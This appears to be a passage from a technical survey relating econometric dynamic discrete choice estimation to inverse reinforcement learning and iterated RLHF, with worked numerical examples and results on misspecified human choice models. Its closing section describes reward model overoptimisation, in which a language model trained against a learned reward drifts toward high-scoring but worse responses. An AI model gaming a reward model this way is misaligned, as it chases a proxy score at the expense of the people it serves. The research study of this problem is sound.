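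θ and P mean the same as before, but P doesn't carry over from one step to the next. The backward pass finds the P that satisfies P = Ψ(θ, P) for every θ it visits. This is Rust's nested fixed point estimator with gradient steps as the outer loop, so the algorithm begins where the K-stage rounds end.

The simple form of the gradient depends on the zero-derivative property, which makes the slope of V in θ equal to the feature total along the person's current path.

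In the two-period example, the only feature is whether the person picks A. Of the 1,000 people observed, 420 did, so the observed total is 0.420 per person. If θ starts at 0, the backward pass gives a 42.4 per cent chance of going on, and the forward pass gives a predicted total of 0.212. The gradient is the difference between the observed and predicted totals, 0.208. With a step size of 2, θ moves to 0.42, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.90 in the first four steps. After ten steps it is 0.989, approaching the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.9905 that the K-stage rounds also reached.

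Suppose that the observer has unlimited data but assumes the cost of going on is 1 when it is really 0.57. The true θ is 1, and the maximum likelihood estimate is 1.295. Starting again from 0, the estimate moves to 0.57, 0.91, 1.10 and 1.20, passing the true value between the second and third steps. An observer who stopped there would get nearly the right answer by luck. Starting from 2, the estimate would fall towards 1.295 and never reach 1. Stopping early is therefore different from choosing a small K, because the result depends on the starting point, whereas each K-stage estimate is the best fit to its own objective.

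### Discounted totals change the weights

Once the likelihood maximization has converged, a small error in the model of human choice should cause the same bias as in a single K-stage round, provided that both methods give each decision the same weight in the likelihood. With discounting, the weights may differ.

Under the softmax, log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Its gradient in θ is φ(s,a), plus β times the expected gradient of V at the next state, minus the gradient of V at the current state. If we multiply the gradient at each step t by β^t and sum over steps, the V terms cancel on average, except for the one at the starting state. This leaves the observed discounted feature total minus the predicted one. So matching discounted totals maximises a likelihood that weights the decision at step t by β^t, whereas econometricians usually weight all decisions equally. Rawat and Rust treat the weighted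 and unweighted gradients as the same, which is exact only when β is 1.

If the model is right, both weightings lead to the true θ with enough data. Suppose instead that the observer again has the cost wrong, the true θ is 1, and the person and the observer both have a discount factor of 0.5. With equal weights, the K-stage estimate is 1.305 after one round and 1.320 in the limit. Matching discounted totals gives 1.520. The choice of weights for the two periods changes the estimate more than ten times as much as K does here, and a researcher could easily make that choice without noticing.

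### A softmax without the zero derivative

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, estimates a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. It draws random samples from that distribution, and more samples only approximate the same distribution more precisely. Rawat and Rust describe its choice model as Boltzmann rationality, in which people expect to make no mistakes later.

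K would matter a lot if someone applied the K-stage method to this model. In the two-period example with a θ of 1 and a cost of 1, a person in this model values period 2 at 1, the full reward from A, and goes on half the time, but picks A only 73.1 per cent of the time on getting there. An observer who takes the future probabilities from the record values period 2 at 0.731θ, and so estimates θ at 1.22 to account for how many people go on. This estimate is wrong even with unlimited data and a correct model. In the second round, the observer replaces the recorded frequencies with the model's assumption that people will always pick the better option, and the estimate becomes exactly 1.

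Always picking A is the best plan in this model, but it lies at the edge of the range of probabilities. Moving away from it makes the plan worse in proportion to the move, so the derivative there is not zero.

### Stopping the policy step early

The backward pass is impractical for a robot arm because its states are continuous. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaces the feature weights with a neural network. It also replaces the backward pass with a policy, which reinforcement learning improves only a little after each change to the reward. Rawat and Rust describe how importance sampling corrects for the policy not being fully trained. Each sampled sequence of actions is weighted by roughly its probability under the best policy for the current reward, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

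This correction matters because the forward pass is more sensitive than the K-stage method to small errors in P. At the model's solution, a small change in P has a first-order effect on the predicted feature total but not on V. Suppose that, in the two-period example with a true θ of 1 and a correct model, the sampling policy always picks A 1 percentage point too rarely. Without importance weights, the estimate of θ settles about 0.024 too high. The same error in P_0 would move the first K-stage estimate by only about 0.0002.

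If both loops converge, the early stopping does no harm. The policy stops changing only when it is the best one for the current reward, and the reward stops changing only when the observed and predicted averages match. When both conditions hold, training has reached a stationary point of the maximum entropy likelihood. If training ends before then, it isn't guaranteed to have reached one.

With a linear reward, the number of inner steps, q, does not change the K-stage method's converged estimate. The proof by Chen and colleagues requires only that the equation being solved not contain the current θ, and that the solver stop changing its estimate only at an exact solution. Neither condition depends on how people choose, so the result holds however wrong the choice model is, and any bias in the estimate is the same for every q. Their results on variance, however, do assume that the model is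 right.

The reward needs to be linear in θ because a solver that stops early can get the value right but its slope in θ wrong. If a state gives a reward of θ in every period and β is 0.9, its value is 10θ. A solver that starts from this value and applies the Bellman equation five times leaves it unchanged. But if θ then rises slightly, five applications raise the value by only 4.1 times the rise in θ, instead of 10 times. The search for θ therefore underestimates how much θ affects future rewards. With a linear reward, the researcher avoids this by solving for the coefficients on θ before the search begins.

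Chen and colleagues show that, with other reward formulas, stopping the solver early changes the large-sample variance by an amount proportional to the solver's error. If the solver repeatedly applies the Bellman equation with a β of 0.9, 35 per cent of its initial error remains after ten steps and 0.5 per cent after fifty. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, faster solvers usually needed only four to six steps. If the model is also wrong, the incorrect slope should change the bias too, because it changes the weight each choice gets.

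### Adversarial methods

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) alternates between training a discriminator and updating a policy. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. The policy update uses reinforcement learning to raise this estimate for the policy's own pairs. The best discriminator outputs d_E(s,a)/(d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)), where d_E(s,a) and d_π(s,a) are the discounted frequencies of the pair under the demonstrator and the policy.

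When the two sets of frequencies match, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. A reward based on it is then the same for every action, so it contains no information about what the demonstrator wants. GAIL therefore has no counterpart to θ or to the bias in Bugni and Ura's theorem. Further alternations bring the policy closer to what the demonstrator does, including any mistakes.

Adversarial IRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), does recover a reward. It restricts the discriminator to the form exp(F)/(exp(F) + π(a|s)), where π is the current policy and

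F = g(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s).

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can equal one half only if F = log P(a|s). If choices follow the softmax and each action has only one possible outcome, log P(a|s) equals r(s,a) + βV(s′) − V(s). This suggests that g is the reward and h is the value. Fu and colleagues proved this is correct up to a constant if outcomes are certain and both g and the true reward depend only on the state. They also trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. The ant learned a new gait with the reward from adversarial IRL, while the GAIL-trained ant failed completely.

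More alternations bring F closer to log P, but inferring the reward from log P still assumes that the person's choices follow the softmax. In the earlier temptation example, the person valued A at 1 more than B but chose as though the difference were 0.5. The log-odds of choosing A over B in the recorded data are 0.5, so F gives A an advantage of 0.5 however long the training lasts.

The discriminator also affects which parts of the model's error matter most. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2023) that, in large samples, using a logistic discriminator is like choosing the weights that minimise variance. When the model is wrong, those weights may give more bias than others, as in Bugni and Ura's bus simulations.

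The table sets these methods beside the K-stage one.

| Method | θ | P | Ψ | What repetition does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-stage | a few reward parameters | assumed future choices, kept from the last round | applied once per round | refits θ with a new P |
| Maximum entropy IRL | feature weights | solved afresh for each θ | applied until P stops changing | climbs one fixed likelihood |
| Guided cost learning | weights of a reward network | the sampling policy | a few policy-improvement steps | climbs the same kind of likelihood, with noise |
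| GAIL | none | the policy in training | a policy step against the discriminator | copies behaviour more closely |
| Adversarial IRL | weights of g and h | the policy in training | a policy step against the discriminator | brings F closer to log P |

### Large state spaces

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, borrow a method from reinforcement learning to estimate θ when the states are continuous. Hotz and Miller's estimator needs Z(s,a), the discounted feature total that a person can expect after taking action a in state s, and a similar total for the shocks. Z satisfies

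Z(s,a) = φ(s,a) + β E[Z(s′,a′) | s,a].

Adusumilli and Eckardt approximate Z by a weighted sum of basis functions, such as powers of the state variables. For each recorded step, the temporal-difference error is φ(s,a) + βZ(s′,a′) − Z(s,a). They choose the weights so that this error is uncorrelated with every basis function, which they do by solving one small linear system. They don't need to model the transitions, because the record contains the next state and action.

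If there are finitely many states and each state–action pair has its own basis function, the method gives the same result as the Hotz–Miller estimate from raw frequencies. It is then the K-stage estimator with K = 1, so Bugni and Ura's theorem applies directly.

With continuous states, errors in the estimated choice probabilities still have no first-order effect on the shock total, because the average of −log P̂ over the actions people actually took is smallest when P̂ is exactly right. Errors in the estimated transitions do have a first-order effect, because people choose their own future actions but not where those actions lead, so V is not at a maximum with respect to the transition probabilities. These transition errors are only of order 1/√n with finitely many states, but they are larger when states are continuous and there is no formula for the transitions, so the estimate of θ converges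 more slowly than 1/√n.

Adusumilli and Eckardt's other method builds up Z in J passes, using any machine-learning method that predicts well. Their bound on the error has two parts. The first is a numerical error that shrinks like β^J, so at a β of 0.95, about 90 passes reduce it to 1 per cent of its starting size. The second is the statistical error of each prediction multiplied by up to 1/(1 − β), which is 20 at the same β, and more passes do not reduce it.

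How fast that statistical error shrinks depends on the number of state variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt cite a guarantee that the error of neural networks shrinks at a rate of about n^(−γ/(2(γ+d))), where d is the number of state variables and γ measures how smooth the function is. It meets the K-stage method's n^(−1/4) requirement only when γ is greater than d. With five state variables and a γ of 2, the formula gives an error of about 0.14 at a million observations, compared with 0.001 for a rate of 1/√n. Networks may do better than the guarantee.

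### Corrected scores and the choice rule

Adusumilli and Eckardt restore the 1/√n rate by correcting the score, the slope of the log-likelihood in θ. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the formula. Let w be the weights on the basis functions, g(θ, w) the average score, and t(w) the average product of the temporal-difference error and the basis functions. At the correct w, t is zero on average. If the estimate ŵ is off by a small amount, g shifts by about g_w(ŵ − w) and t by about t_w(ŵ − w), where the subscript denotes a derivative. The combination

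g(θ, ŵ) − g_w t_w⁻¹ t(ŵ)

is therefore free of the error in ŵ to first order. The researcher has to estimate w on one half of the data and compute the corrected score on the other. On the half used for fitting, t(ŵ) is exactly zero and there would be no correction.

In simulations of a firm's decisions to enter a market, with five continuous state variables and a correct model, Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimators had about a tenth of the mean squared error of estimators that divide the states into cells.

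Statisticians call such a score locally robust, but it does not protect against a slightly wrong choice model. With unlimited data ŵ has no error, so the correction is zero and the estimate doesn't change. In the temptation example, the observer knew the choice probabilities exactly and one round still gave a θ of 0.647 instead of 1. A corrected score would also give 0.647. The shock total is insensitive to errors in P̂ whatever rule people follow, but it too depends on the choice model, because it uses −log P as the average shock, which assumes Gumbel shocks. Bugni and Ura similarly distinguish their own setting, where both steps of the estimation may be slightly wrong, from earlier work by Chernozhukov and colleagues, which protects against a slightly wrong first step.

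van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, go further and let both the reward and the transitions take any form. They use log P(a|s) in place of the reward. The true reward equals log P(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)], and over a whole sequence the V terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. So log P gives the right difference in value between any two policies. When θ is 1 in the two-period example, stopping and going on to pick A are both worth 0, leaving out the shocks. The logarithms of their probabilities are both −0.862. Going on to pick B is worth 1 less, and its log-probability is −1.862.

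Their estimators also correct for first-stage error and have valid confidence intervals. This removes one kind of misspecification, a wrong formula for the reward, but van der Laan and colleagues still assume the softmax rule and a known discount factor. For the tempted person, going on to pick A is worth 0.5 more under log P than going on to pick B. More data narrows the confidence interval around 0.5, even though the true difference is 1.

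GLADIUS, from Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), also allows a flexible reward. One neural network represents Q and another represents the expected value of the next state, and the reward is Q minus β times that expected value. GLADIUS needs the second network because squaring the temporal-difference error adds noise from the next state. If the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability and β is 0.9, even the exact Q has an average squared error of 0.81. The second network estimates this noise so GLADIUS can subtract it.

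Rawat and Rust report that, if the networks can represent the true functions, the error of GLADIUS shrinks like 1/T + 1/N, where T is the number of training steps and N is the sample size. T counts the steps taken to optimize a single objective, so it is not K. A reward this flexible can fit any choice probabilities that are all above zero, as the two-period model can when its cost is a free parameter, so K makes no difference.

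### What transfers

Rawat and Rust's survey contains no theorem about small model errors in iterated IRL and does not cite Bugni and Ura. The large-sample results for the newer methods assume that people follow the model's choice rule. On this evidence, it remains open whether the result carries over to neural rewards.

A theorem for inverse reinforcement learning would have to concern a quantity that the choices determine, such as the difference in value between two policies. Network weights could not simply replace θ, because many sets of weights produce the same reward function and the bias in any one weight therefore means little. The proof would also have to show that the first-stage errors are small enough for their products to vanish, and that the training loops converge.

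| Claim | Does it transfer to IRL? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A small model error causes the same first-order bias for every K | Exactly | one softmax chooser, finite states, a few identified reward parameters, the same record in every round |
| The number of inner steps, q, does not change the converged estimate | Exactly, even if the model is badly wrong | reward linear in θ |
| The bias is the same for every K with continuous states or neural networks | Not proved | would need first-stage errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and loops that settle |
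| An unfinished policy does little harm | Only with added conditions | accurate importance weights, or training until both loops settle |
| K does not matter under Boltzmann rationality | No | the derivative is not zero |
| More alternations in GAIL leave the bias in θ unchanged | No | GAIL has no θ |
| The theorem covers rounds that collect new choices | No | it assumes the same data throughout |

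## How large an error can a wrong choice model cause in the learned reward?

A slightly wrong choice model can cause a small or very large error in the learned reward. In the econometric theory, the bias in θ is proportional to the model's error when that error is small. Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of human choice can cause very large errors in the learned reward. The two results are compatible because they allow different kinds of reward function and measure the error differently.

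### Which mistakes preserve the ranking of plans

Let f be the choice model an observer assumes and g the rule people actually follow. With unlimited data, the observer sees the choice probabilities g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and infers some reward R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when R_h is guaranteed to have the same best policies as R\*, and when to rank all policies in the same order. They rank policies by expected discounted reward, without shocks or entropy bonuses.

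| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | a wrong amount of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

Boltzmann rationality tolerates many mistakes about the best policies because the observer assumes the most frequent action is the best one, which is true for everyone in that cell of the table. The maximum entropy model lacks this protection because it assumes that people allow for their own later randomness, so their most frequent action may not be the one an optimal planner would take.

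If the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, no model in the table can guarantee that the learned reward has even the right best policies. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. In 2023, they had presumed that it would give one, but left the question for later work.

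### A distance between rewards

Measuring the error in a learned reward function requires a distance between reward functions. The sum of squared differences works badly because it can be large when two functions rank policies identically and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Doubling every reward can change the sum a lot without changing the ranking, while two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together but reverse each other's rankings.

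Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which ignores differences between rewards that don't affect how they rank policies. It replaces each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among all rewards that differ from it only by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. It then rescales the result to length one. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between their rescaled versions. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives all policies the same rank is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't.

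The STARC distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The largest possible loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance and at least a smaller constant times it. A large distance therefore always means that some such replacement would do harm.

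Skalse and Abate call an assumed choice model f ε-robust to the true model g if every learned reward R_h that fits people's behaviour under f is within ε of the true reward R\*. The same bound must hold if people do follow f, f must be able to reproduce any behaviour g produces, and f and g must differ. A model fails if even one pair of rewards breaks the bound.

The analysis covers only mistakes that still allow a perfect fit, because f must be able to reproduce the behaviour. Bugni and Ura's theorem covers mistakes that no value of θ can compensate for, so the two theories largely describe different errors.

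### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, and actions have some effect on what happens next, then no standard model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. They explain the proof with three states, where a person can go from the start to the end either directly or through a middle state. The two-period example has the same structure, so its numbers can illustrate the result.

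Let the penalty for going on and the true θ both be 1, as before, and let the person's discount factor be 0.9. Under the softmax rule, they go on 54.5 per cent of the time, and when they do, they pick A 73.1 per cent of the time. The observer knows both probabilities exactly but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and the reward can take any form.

We can lower both period 2 rewards by some number x and raise the reward for going on by 0.91x without changing the observer's fit, because this is potential-based shaping at a discount factor of 0.91. For someone who discounts by 0.9, this makes going on worth 0.01x more, and x can be arbitrarily large. The table compares the true reward with two rewards that both fit perfectly. The last two columns use the person's own discount factor.

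| Reward | Going on | A | B | Value of going on, then A | STARC distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| fitted, x = 0 | −1.013 | 1 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.004 |
| fitted, x = 1,000 | 908.987 | −999 | −1,000 | 9.89 | 0.80 |

Under the true reward, stopping is the best plan and going on to pick B is the worst. Under the reward in the last row, stopping is the worst plan, nearly 9 units below going on to pick B. Such an error could still occur if the discount factors were closer together, because a larger x would offset the smaller difference.

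### Wrong transitions and near-indifference

The proof for wrong transition probabilities also moves reward to places where the observer can't detect it. In Skalse and Abate's example, people walk on a slippery grid. Someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward moves have the opposite rewards and straight vertical moves have none, the two functions imply identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who wrongly believes the person walked on a dry grid can't tell which function is correct.

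Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the choice probabilities can cause large errors in the learned reward. Under the softmax, a person whose reward for A is 0.01 higher than for B picks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person whose reward for B is 0.01 higher picks A 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which is a STARC distance of 1. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because adding 1,000 to the reward for both options makes the rewards large without strengthening the preference.

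This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the person barely cares which option they get and the wrong one lowers their reward by only 0.01. The STARC distance rescales every reward to the same length, so this mistake produces as large a distance as reversing a strong preference would.

### Why the econometric bias is smaller

Econometricians would normally fix B's reward at zero, which forces x to be zero. The fitted cost is then wrong by only 0.013, and halving the error in the discount factor would halve that. The same mistake about discounting therefore produces a STARC distance of 0.004 if the observer restricts the reward in this way, and 0.80 otherwise.

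Skalse and Abate note that a restriction on the reward helps only if the true reward satisfies it, which is difficult to check when the reward is still being learned. In their example, the reward is attached to a single transition, so a wrong discount factor does no harm because discounting no longer affects which policy is best.

The effect of a bias also depends on how far θ is from zero. A bias of 0.03 is minor if θ is 1 but changes the sign if θ is −0.01. A bias proportional to the model's error can therefore still reverse a weak preference, so the perturbation result does not contradict the econometric formula.

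The effect of the error also depends on the discount factor used for planning. The STARC distance of 0.80 compares both rewards at the person's discount factor of 0.9. If a machine plans with the reward in the last row and keeps the observer's factor of 0.91, it values going on to pick A at −0.10 and going on to pick B at −1.01. These are almost exactly the true values, so the machine correctly stops. Correcting the discount factor to 0.9 afterwards, without refitting the reward, causes the harm.

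This is true generally in the maximum entropy model. An observer who evaluates the learned reward with the assumed discount factor and transitions ranks policies by the discounted sum of log P, as in van der Laan and colleagues' method. Evaluating the person's reward with their own discount factor ranks policies by the same sum with a slightly different discount, so the two rankings are nearly the same in a given environment with known transitions.

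This protection disappears in a new setting, for example if 1 per cent of the people who go on never reach period 2. Under the reward in the last row, still with a discount factor of 0.91, the value of going on to pick A then rises from −0.10 to about 9.0, although the true value hardly changes. The reward with B fixed at zero gives −0.11, because it contains no huge numbers that have to cancel.

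A correct choice model does not solve this problem. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by the standard models is harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward, but the learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a different one. Watching people in several environments can help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that the reward is guaranteed to transfer if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough, even if the reward is not fully identified.

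### A more favourable bound

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that the data determine a single θ. This assumption rules out the freedom to choose x.

Hong and colleagues begin with a bad case. A person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 hugely overestimate the value of a tiny interval around 1, and so choose 1 too. The interval can be so narrow that the assumed model is almost exactly right overall, yet the inference is as wrong as it can be. They prove that an overestimate of this kind exists for any data set with continuous actions, but consider it unlikely in practice because it has to occur exactly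 at the observed choices.

Their positive result assumes that the log-likelihood is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed model from people's actual choices at the true θ. With unlimited data, moving from the true θ to the estimate raises the average log-likelihood by as much as it lowers this divergence. The rise is at most D, because the divergence can't fall below zero. Since the curvature is at least c, the squared distance between the true θ and the estimate is at most 2D/c.

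For small errors, D is proportional to the square of the error in the choice probabilities, so the bound on θ is proportional to that error, as in the econometric theory. In the earlier example, where a person discounted by 0.5 and the observer assumed no discounting, D was 0.053 and the curvature was about 0.36. This gives a bound of roughly 0.55, and the actual error in θ was 0.33.

Hong and colleagues also bound D by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, but the multiple can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their bound on D is 500. In their grid experiments, θ lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9.

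Skalse and Abate object that the concavity condition is opaque and that real data rarely determine a unique reward. Hong and colleagues themselves give a small navigation problem that violates concavity. Going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of θ.

### Experiments with wrong human models

The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small simulated worlds, far simpler than the tasks developers now train AI systems to do.

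Hong and colleagues simulated walkers on three grids of 8 by 4 squares, where 30 per cent of moves slipped in an unintended direction. A goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. The walkers either discounted future rewards too heavily or underestimated how often they would slip. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with D.

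They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The observer's task was to infer the pad's position. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, in a known range, and none tested the flexible rewards that cause problems in Skalse and Abate's proofs.

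In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) got worse results with more varied biases. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards, and simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and so on. Treating these people as merely noisy could leave the observer with less accurate beliefs about the reward than making no inference at all. Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, was often much better.

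The biases themselves were not the main obstacle to learning the reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all of them, so even an observer with the correct model of the driver learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half of the available information.

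An observer can also be wrong about which options people considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices. If the shopper never notices the cheaper pack, more data makes the mistake worse, because every purchase raises the robot's estimate of how much they prefer the expensive one.

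Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. They drew the person's options and the robot's assumed options at random, with 24 trials for each type of mismatch. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earns than one that knows the person's real options.

| Person's options | Robot's assumed options | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
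| include the best one | overlap with the person's | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| lack the best one | include all of the person's, and more | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| lack the best one | overlap with the person's | 2.059 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the averages come from a minority of bad cases. In the worst of them, the person picked the better of two poor routes, but every alternative on the robot's list was better than the one chosen, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since the worst mistakes arise when the robot's list leaves out the poor alternatives that the person rejected.

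### People who are trying to teach

People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose informative actions instead of simply good ones. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone going about their day may use the grass or the pavement, but a teacher will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone going about their day, or the reverse.

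They prove that mistaking an ordinary actor for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for an ordinary actor. The proof combines two comparisons. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary actor, because the teacher adapts to it. With an ordinary actor, that robot also does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it has the right model.

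Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people recruited online, who moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, which gave eight possible rewards. In the teaching half of the design, people also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with ordinary actors than the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did with teachers. The robot that expected ordinary behaviour also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to variation in how much people teach, which hurts the robot that relies on teaching more than it hurts the other.

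More recent papers treat this sensitivity as an established problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that reward inference can be very brittle when the behaviour model is wrong, including in continuous-control tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model people more accurately assume their behaviour stays fixed over time, which is untrue of anyone still learning the task.

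### Why good predictions don't show that the reward is right

In the discounting example, the observer can't distinguish the two fitted rewards by testing how well they predict choices set aside from fitting, because both predict every choice probability exactly.

Milli and Dragan found that a model with higher predictive accuracy can make a robot's inferences about the reward worse. Their model of teaching came from cognitive science and predicted the demonstrations fairly well, yet the robot that used it inferred the reward less accurately. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help.

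A model of human choice can predict every choice probability closely and still lead to the wrong reward. Suppose people with one reward pick option A 52 per cent of the time, and people with another pick it 48 per cent of the time. One model predicts 49 per cent for the first reward and 51 per cent for the second, so it is off by 3 points each time. A cruder model predicts 90 and 10 per cent, so it is off by 38 points each time. After 10,000 choices by someone with the first reward, A's share will be close to 52 per cent. Under the more accurate model, the second reward fits this better, because 51 is closer to 52 than 49 is. Under the cruder model, the first reward fits better, which is correct. Inferring a reward depends on how behaviour differs from one reward to another, and the more accurate model has that difference backwards.

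## What changes when each round collects new human choices?

All the methods so far estimate rewards from a record of choices that stays fixed while the computation repeats. In iterated RLHF, the record itself changes. Each round has five steps:

1. The current language model writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the response they prefer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a neural network that gives each response a score.
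4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.
5. The retrained model writes the pairs for the next round.

Step 3 usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring response i to response j equal the difference between their scores, r(i) − r(j). This is the softmax rule for a choice between two options. The person chooses once and no later choice depends on it, so the policy mapping Ψ contains no assumed future probabilities. The K-stage method would therefore return the same scores for every K, so any change between rounds has to come from the new comparisons.

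### Unfamiliar responses and wrong choice rules

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that RLHF makes two approximations. It turns pairwise comparisons into a single score for each response, and it relies on those scores for responses unlike any that people have compared.

New comparisons can correct errors of the second kind. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words, and the first language model never writes more than that. The reward model may then keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and reinforcement learning will push the language model towards 2,000 words. The reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called overoptimisation. In the next round, people reject the 2,000-word answers, and the refitted reward model stops favouring them.

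A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons depends heavily on the data it was fitted to. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, fitted a separate reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model fitted to UltraFeedback ranked 82 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Two models fitted to safety-focused datasets ranked 74 and 75 per cent correctly.

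More comparisons probably won't correct an error in the choice rule, however. Someone who overlooks a certain kind of factual mistake will probably overlook it in the next thousand comparisons too. The extra data measure this oversight more precisely, but the reward model still treats it as a preference.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much new rounds reduce overoptimisation. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the language model answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark. Instead of asking people to choose between responses, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained the language model for 6,000 steps against the newly fitted reward model, and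 used the 7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

The researchers tracked this judged score as the language model moved away from its starting point, measuring distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its responses from the starting model's. In the first round, the score collapsed and turned negative beyond a distance of about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, whether they discarded the old comparisons, kept a sample, or pooled everything.

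Pooling did best, particularly at distances between 50 and 200, but it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Wolf and colleagues note that more data reduces overoptimisation even within a single round. But discarding all the old comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so comparing fresh responses seems to help in itself.

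Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using only the latest one when the models were small, but did almost as well as pooling the data when they were larger. Restarting the language model from its original state in every round was the most reliable approach. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover; its average judged score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

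The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. The models were small by current standards, so gains may level off at a different point in larger ones.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a larger language model, with 9 billion parameters, and updated both it and the reward model after every batch of 64 comparisons. Their full method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a method that collected 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses before any training. They extrapolate that the reduction in comparisons needed would reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

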